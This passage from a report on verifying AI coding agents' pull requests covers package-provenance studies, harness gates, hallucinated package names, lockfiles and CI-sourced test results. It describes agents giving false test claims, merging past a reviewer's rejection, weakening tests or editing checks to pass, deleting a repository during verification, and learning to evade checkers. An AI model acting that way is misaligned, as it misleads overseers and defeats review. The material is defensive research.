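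*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) looked for signs that lenient review at one company was letting faulty AI-written code through. In the week after an AI-labelled pull request was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix than after other pull requests. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, which suggests that these authors were simply busier.

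After adjustment for this, the difference in bug fixes was only 0.3 points. The reported p-value of 0.78 implies a margin of error of about two points either way. This is mildly reassuring about the code, although the study calls the result suggestive because it could link requests to later fixes only loosely. It is weak evidence about metadata, since a wrong issue number or a false claim about testing may never lead to a bug fix.

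### More changes and more to check

Reviewers may find it harder to be thorough as agents produce more work. Spotify reported that AI-assisted development had more than doubled the number of changes it merged each month (InfoQ, *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development*, 2026). Teams also reported pressure on reviews in a survey by JetBrains, which sells tools for developers (Pogorelec, *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery*, 2026).

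Checking details outside the diff adds to this work. The invented pull request about spreadsheet exports contained six statements, each of which had to be checked against a different record. If each check took two minutes, a reviewer with ten similar requests a day would spend two hours on the descriptions alone. Checking the claim that the change fixes the users' problem would probably take longer, because someone has to reproduce the fault.

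People interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues felt they had to review everything again after each correction, because the agent might have changed other parts of the code. If the agent also rewrites the description, it may introduce new false statements.

Developers also have to understand code they did not write, which *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) identifies as one of the main demands of supervising agents. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues spent quite a bit of time working out how to change something as small as a font size. According to *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, less experienced developers report both the largest productivity gains from AI and the most difficulty reviewing its output.

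Gong and colleagues suggest that reviewers look for empty diffs, placeholder text, and descriptions that seem too short for the amount of code. These checks are quick enough for a busy reviewer, but a detailed, fluent description of a nonexistent package would pass all three.

Some of the reviewing could be done by the person who gave the agent the task. In *Anti-patterns*, Simon Willison, a software developer, advises people not to submit code for review until they have reviewed it themselves. He adds, "Agents write convincing looking pull request descriptions. You need to review these too!" He also recommends small changes and evidence of testing, such as notes on manual tests, screenshots or a video of the feature working.

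A request's author is often in a better position than the reviewer to check the description, because they know what they asked for and may have the session log, where they can look up whether the agent ran the tests and on which version of the code. One careful check by the author can also save several reviewers from repeating it. Willison's advice comes from experience, and nobody appears to have measured how many false statements it would catch. It could backfire if an author only skims the description and reviewers assume someone has already checked it.

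## How to build verification into the pipeline

An agent may install the packages named in a pull request before anyone reviews it, and installing a package can run its code. Some checks therefore have to happen during the agent's session. Agents could run these checks themselves, but a recent experiment found that they almost never do.

### Whether agents check software before installing it

Some projects publish provenance signals, which are files that help users confirm where software came from. A signed release has a cryptographic signature that users can check against the project's published key. A provenance attestation is a signed statement of the source code and build system used to produce the software. A software bill of materials lists the software's components, and a channel declaration lists the project's official accounts and websites.

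*Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (Shan, 2026) tested whether agents use these signals. Shan registered the analysis plan before the first trial, chose three supercomputing and three quantum computing research projects, and made nine copies of each. One copy was unmodified. Four each had a different kind of signal, and another had all four. Two had a signature or attestation from someone the project had not named, as a forged copy would. The last had metadata files that contradicted each other.

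In each trial, an agent received one copy and a request to install it. Shan scored the trials from logs of the files and commands the agent used, not from the agent's own account of what it did.

In nine of 1,920 trials (0.5%), the agent opened a signal before it had installed the software. Three of those nine sessions ended without an installation. No agent ran a command to verify a signal, so none could have detected the forged ones. Adding signals made no measurable difference to how often agents opened them. Agents opened a signal in eight of the 1,344 trials where Shan had added signals and in none of the 384 trials with unmodified copies.

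Shan also ran a smaller test of three stronger models (the last three in the table), using only the unmodified copies and those with all four signals.

| Model | Trials | Opened a signal first | Cost per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 1,200 | 0 | None (run locally) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 360 | 0 | $0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 360 | 9 | $0.10 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72 | 1 | $0.05 |
| GPT-5.6 | 72 | 0 | $0.07 |
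| Claude Fable 5 | 50 | 0 | $1.00 |

The evidence about the stronger models is weaker than it looks in the table, because about half of their trials used unmodified copies with no added signal to open. GPT-5.6 opened no signals in the 36 trials that had them, so its true rate of opening them could be as high as 8% (one-sided 95% limit).

The 0.5% figure also depends heavily on the small Qwen model, which supplied most of the trials and usually finished in two steps. The other two models in the main test opened a signal in nine of 720 trials (1.25%), all in two of the six projects. The agents had no network access, so most of their installations failed for lack of other packages. The user had also given them the project's files directly, so checking where the files came from may have seemed unnecessary. Agents that choose packages from a public registry might behave differently.

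### Why the harness should do the checking

Shan concludes that the harness has to verify software, because neither a more expensive model nor an approval step led to verification. One of the two harnesses in the experiment asked for approval before every command, but a script granted all 4,498 requests, so the result does not show what a careful person would have done. Shan did not test a harness that verifies signals.

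Bagmar and Saraf (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*. They gave agents setup instructions with planted problems, such as a misspelled package name, an untrusted source or a version with a known weakness. None of the four harnesses they tested checked installations automatically. Changing only the harness could change the result. The same model caught one untrusted source in all ten runs in one harness, but in only nine of 30 runs after they changed the harness. It caught another untrusted source less often in the first harness than after the change.

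Telling the agents to think about security helped, but only with the kind of problem that the instructions named. An automatic check of each package's name, source and version before installation caught most of the remaining problems.

A check also has to be able to stop the agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the work goes ahead, from a gate, which blocks the next step. In the session the developer Jeff described, Codex rejected a merge, but Claude had sent the merge command in the same batch as the command to read the verdict. A harness can prevent this by blocking the merge until that exact version of the code is approved.

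The agent must not be able to edit the checks either. If it can add a package to the approved list or change the CI settings, it can effectively approve its own work.

### Why an existence check is not enough

An existence check automatically tests whether a named package, link, function or line exists. For packages, it can pass a fabricated name or reject a real one.

Checking that a package name exists in a registry doesn't show that the package is the right one or that it is safe. If a model suggests `pip install tabula` for extracting tables from PDF files, the name passes the check because it is on PyPI. But Schipper found that `tabula` is an unrelated program for formatting text tables, last released in 2012. The PDF tool is called `tabula-py`. An attacker's package would also pass, as Spracklen and colleagues pointed out in 2024. So would 13 npm names that Churilov found in models'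 answers, because npm had replaced malware under those names with placeholders that still count as existing packages.

The opposite error is rejecting working code. For example, `@ember/service` is a valid Ember import, but npm does not list it as a package. The check should treat import statements differently from install commands, because only an install command needs the registry to have a package with exactly that name.

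A lookup can fail even when the package exists. Churilov recorded server errors and timeouts as "unknown" rather than absent. Without that third result, a registry outage would make every package look invented.

The program that collects the names can also make mistakes. Schipper's first script picked up the words "installation", "both" and "binaries" from ordinary sentences the agents wrote. All three were registered package names, so they passed the existence check.

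### A detector with two layers

The first layer of the detector in *Names Can Hurt* looks up each name on PyPI and flags those with no entry. Before flagging a name, it checks a list of 24 import names that differ from their package names, such as `cv2` for `opencv-python`. A second layer is meant to catch bad packages that do exist.

If the package exists, the second layer uses a random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees, to estimate whether the package is suspicious. The forest uses eight features of the package's name, such as its similarity to the names of popular packages, and two features from the registry: the number of maintainers and whether there is a GitHub link.

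Raj and Sahu tested the detector on two small Llama models' answers to 300 programming requests, about a third of which they had designed to provoke invented names. The detector checked 823 package names and flagged 179, half of which were already on PyPI. Raj and Sahu conclude that about half of the package names the models invented had already been registered as lookalikes.

That conclusion is too strong. The 179 flags include repeated names, and `pil` accounts for 36 of the 90 flags whose names were on PyPI. `PIL` is the correct import name for Pillow, a popular image package, and `faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage` are also import names of real packages. Together, these six names account for 54 of the 90 flags.

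The detector collected names from import statements as well as install commands, but used its list of import names only when PyPI had no entry. It may therefore have flagged correct code in many of those 54 cases. Raj and Sahu did not check whether every registered package was a lookalike or a small legitimate project.

The detector's accuracy is uncertain too. Raj and Sahu found that many of the package names in their first test had also been in the training data, so they separated the two sets. The detector then scored between 0.83 and 1.00 on F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. But each model's test contained only two to 12 invented names, and for the two models with just two, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to 1.

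A much simpler rule, which accepted any package with a listed maintainer or a GitHub link, did just as well, scoring 0.99 on average against the random forest's 0.98. A package that does not exist has neither, so the test would have been easy if most of its invented names were unregistered. Raj and Sahu do not say how many were registered, although the second layer has to judge only registered names.

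An attacker can easily add a GitHub link to a malicious package, and a new legitimate package may not have one yet. Suspicious metadata is therefore a good reason for a person to review a package, but normal metadata is weak evidence that the package is safe.

### Approved packages and lockfiles

A project can combine existence checks with other checks, starting with those that take the least effort and give the most certain results. The invented pull request about spreadsheet exports contains six claims to check: that it adds `ledger-csv-stream` 2.3.1, closes issue 418, follows the package's guide, addresses a security advisory, passes all tests and fixes the cut-off exports that users reported. The results below are also invented.

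The first check runs before the agent installs anything. The harness compares the package's name, source and version with the project's list of approved packages. `ledger-csv-stream` is not on the list, so the harness pauses until a maintainer has looked at the package's owner, history and code. If the maintainer approves it, the project records it in a lockfile, which lists the exact version of every package and usually a hash, a short fingerprint of its contents. Later installations fail if the contents no longer match the hash.

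This check stops invented names, even ones an attacker has registered, and would also stop `tabula`. It misses a harmful package that the maintainer approves by mistake, and the lockfile will then keep installing that package.

Verification mainly takes up the maintainer's time. Agents rarely add a new dependency, but one package can bring in many others. Bagmar and Saraf cite earlier research showing that installing an average npm package means trusting 79 packages from other developers.

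### Links, issues and advisories

Next, a program opens the guide, issue 418 and the advisory. It can compare the advisory's list of affected versions with the old library's entry in the lockfile, but a model or a person has to read the issue and the guide.

All three pages in the example exist, but each has a problem. Issue 418 is a request for larger fonts, and the complaint about exports is issue 481. The guide recommends the agent's settings, but for version 1 of the package. The advisory applies only to versions of the old library that predate the one the project was using.

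Opening the links catches dead pages, and reading the pages catches mismatches like these. Neither step catches a page that is itself false, so a pull request that accurately cited one of the fabricated SQLite advisories would pass. Some links will also stay unresolved because many sites block automated visits. Fetching a few pages takes very little compute, but reading them carefully takes a person's time or an extra call to a model.

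### Functions and line numbers

A program then checks version 2.3.1 of the package for the functions, settings and line numbers that the change mentions. The version matters. JFrog's researchers disproved several SQLite advisories by looking in the exact versions the advisories cited.

Existing tools can do much of this checking for functions. A compiler or type checker can report a call to a function that does not exist or that takes different arguments. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends such tools as lightweight checks before running the whole program, partly because they give repeatable results. Here, the type checker finds that one setting from the version 1 guide has a new name in version 2.3.1, and the agent corrects it.

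These tools miss functions that a program creates while it runs, and they work poorly on packages without type information. They also accept a real function that is the wrong one for the job, which was the most common error in the LibEvoBench tests. Most of the work in using them is setting them up and dealing with false alarms.

### The description and the final diff

The agent has now changed its code, so its description may be out of date. A program can check whether the files, packages and versions in the description appear in the final diff, and a model can check whether the description matches what the diff does. In the example, the model flags a change in how dates appear in exported files, which is in the diff but missing from the description.

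This check catches changes that the agent claimed but never made, and some that it made but didn't mention. It cannot judge statements about anything outside the diff. Simple rules are also unreliable, as Gong and colleagues' method missed nearly half of the misaligned descriptions in its test. A model may do better, but it has to repeat the comparison after every new commit, which adds cost and chances of a false alarm.

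### Test results

The harness should take test results from CI, not from the agent. It can replace the agent's "All tests pass" with a line giving the commit and the number of tests that ran, failed, and were skipped. *Bounded Loops* (2026) proposes a system that doesn't use an agent's own claim to decide whether its work passes. The harness should also flag any change to the tests, because an agent can get a pass by weakening a test.

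Using CI results catches invented test runs and runs on an earlier version of the code. It does not catch faults the tests don't cover, or tests that expect the wrong result. It takes computing time and, for large projects, delays each merge.

### Claims that remain

The claim that the change fixes users' cut-off exports is still unchecked. A model can search the trajectory for evidence. Yang and colleagues' FaithDetector did this and found 87% of the false or unsupported claims in their test. In the example, the model finds that the agent exported 50,000 rows of made-up data without losing any. But nobody had reproduced the cut-off exports on the old code, so the harness labels the claim "unverified".

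This step can catch overstated claims that the earlier checks don't cover. It misses some false claims and can miss important omissions in the report. It also requires a complete trajectory, which may be long and take a lot of compute for a model to read.

Reviewers can use the label to decide where to spend time. Running a file that caused the fault through the old and new versions of the program would give much better evidence than rereading the log.

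### An audit by a person

Finally, a person audits a random sample of pull requests against the original records. The sample has to include changes that passed every automatic check, because any errors the checks missed would be there.

An audit can reveal kinds of error that nobody designed a check for, but a small audit provides little information about rare errors. If a person audits 50 pull requests and finds no false details, up to 6% of all pull requests could still contain one. Those 50 audits would take ten hours if each pull request had six statements and each statement took two minutes to check. A team can learn more in the same time by also planting some known errors and counting how many the automatic checks catch.

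The table shows how the example's description might change.

| Original statement | What the checks found | Revised statement |
|---|---|---|
| Adds `ledger-csv-stream` 2.3.1 | The package was new to the project | Adds `ledger-csv-stream` 2.3.1, which a maintainer has approved |
| Closes #418 | Issue 418 is about fonts | Relates to #481 |
| Settings follow the package's guide | The guide covers version 1 | Settings follow the version 1 guide, with one renamed for 2.3.1 |
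| Addresses a security advisory | The project's version was not affected | Deleted |
| All tests pass | CI ran 209 tests on the final commit and skipped three | 209 tests passed and three did not run (link to CI log) |
| Fixes the cut-off exports | Nobody had reproduced the fault | Unverified |

The revised description says "Relates to #481" because "Closes" would make GitHub close the issue before anyone knew whether the fault was gone. The description also needs a sentence about the new date format.

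### Reports that carry their evidence

An agent could write much of the revised description itself if it had to attach evidence to each claim. Yang and colleagues suggest that a claim of success should name the version of the work it concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it and anything still unverified. The original description said:

> The change fixes the cut-off exports that users reported.

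A faithful version would be:

> At the final commit, an export of 50,000 made-up rows finished with no rows missing (link to log). Nobody has used the old code to reproduce the fault users encountered, so we don't yet know whether this change fixes it.

This version keeps the useful result and gives the reader a next step. "This change may affect exports" would also be true, but it leaves out the successful test. Yang and colleagues therefore propose testing agents' reports against both overstated and over-cautious versions of the same work.

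They recommend a similar format for notes that one agent leaves for another. The notes would record established results with their evidence and list pending checks separately, so that the next agent does not mistake a plan for a finished task.

In *Experiments in Agentic AI, Part III*, Harvey built a group of agents to write about themes in Beatles songs. A research agent had to record each piece of evidence as a quotation with its song title, and later agents could use only those records. A checking agent then removed two quotations credited to "Julia" because, according to the records, they came from "Baby's in Black".

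But the final report still credited two lines from "Yer Blues" to "For No One". Harvey had also found that the system reported "limited data" on the early albums when its search had missed lyrics that were in the collection. A link to evidence therefore helps only if the evidence is right, and a failed search is weak evidence that something does not exist.

### Which measures researchers have tested

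Bagmar and Saraf tested automatic checks before installation, Rao and colleagues a link checker, and Yang and colleagues a model that compared reports with trajectories. Nobody appears to have tested the whole series of checks together. Yang and colleagues also propose evidence-carrying reports, but have not measured whether these lead people to make better decisions.

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the broadest test of checks in a harness, compared 17 designs using seven models. It measured whether agents' work was correct, not whether their reports were true. The agents rarely checked their work along the way, and a recognised check followed only 6% to 14% of the steps in which they edited files.

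The table gives the average change in the share of tasks solved, in percentage points. Each range covers several versions of a design.

| Design | Command-line tasks | Programming tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to verify at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 |
| Reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 |
| A request or demand to recheck before finishing | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 |
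| Review by a separate model | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

Review by a separate model was the most consistent design and raised costs by at most 25%. The reviewer could run its own checks but not change the work. Versions that simply rejected the agent's first attempt to finish and told it to continue cost about 50% to 75% more than having no extra checks.

More checking can also do damage. In one run, an agent told to verify its work deleted a repository to prepare for another test. This removed part of its solution, and the task failed. The same model had passed without the instruction. A harness can reduce this risk by running checks on a separate copy of the work.

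If a reviewer finds a fault and the agent fixes it, a claim that the work is complete is more likely to be true. These designs may therefore also improve reports, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure this.

### False alarms

Every extra check can block a sound change. If seven checks each wrongly block 2% of sound pull requests, independently of one another, together they will block about 13%. Developers who see many false alarms may start to ignore the real ones.

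Some false alarms have simple causes. When one tester in *Names Can Hurt* typed "Install requests, flask and pandas", the detector treated "and" as a package. The detector's first version still flagged packages in 79% of requests after its retries. Improvements, mainly to how it collected and matched names, cut this to about 30% on an overlapping set of requests.

A team can limit disruption by blocking a change only when a record clearly contradicts it, such as a lockfile with a different hash. It can send uncertain results to a person, along with the evidence. Some false claims will still get past the automatic checks, but the reader will know which claims nobody has confirmed.

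Checks also need maintenance. *Bounded Loops* describes two ways they decay. A stale check starts rejecting good work, and people soon complain. A hollow check still runs but no longer tests anything useful, for example because the project has moved its package list to a file the check does not read. It draws no complaints because it always passes. The paper proposes running the same set of known cases through each check as the project changes, to see whether it still catches the bad ones.

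### What a signature can establish

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. It does not show that the file is safe or that its description is true. An attacker can sign malware with their own key, so the harness also has to check that the key belongs to the project. A signed commit message can also contain an invented test result.

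A signed CI record that includes the commit's hash could show that a test result belongs to the final code and that the agent did not edit the result, though the tests themselves might still be poor.

Requiring signatures for every package would block a lot of legitimate software. In an audit of 30 supercomputing and quantum computing projects, Shan found that two published signed releases, one had an attestation, and none had a software bill of materials. A harness could verify signatures where they exist and check other packages against an approved list.

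### Agents that learn to satisfy the checker

Developers could use a checker's verdicts to train agents to report more accurately. Yang and colleagues warn that this might instead teach agents to evade an imperfect checker. An agent might learn to phrase false claims in ways the checker tends to miss. If training penalised only false claims, an agent could also improve its score by saying less.

Yang and colleagues suggest scoring the work and the report separately, so that an agent gets credit for accurately reporting a failure. They also propose a comparison with over-cautious reports, which would show whether the score rewards vagueness. They have not tested either method in training.

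Checking that a function exists or that a package's hash matches is harder to game than asking a model whether a claim "goes beyond the evidence", because better wording might sway the model but cannot affect the other two checks. Jarmak warns more generally that a score can keep rising after the quality it is meant to measure has stopped improving. A team could watch for this by keeping the results of its human audits out of training. If the automatic score rose while the auditors found as many false claims as before, the agents would probably be learning to satisfy the checker.
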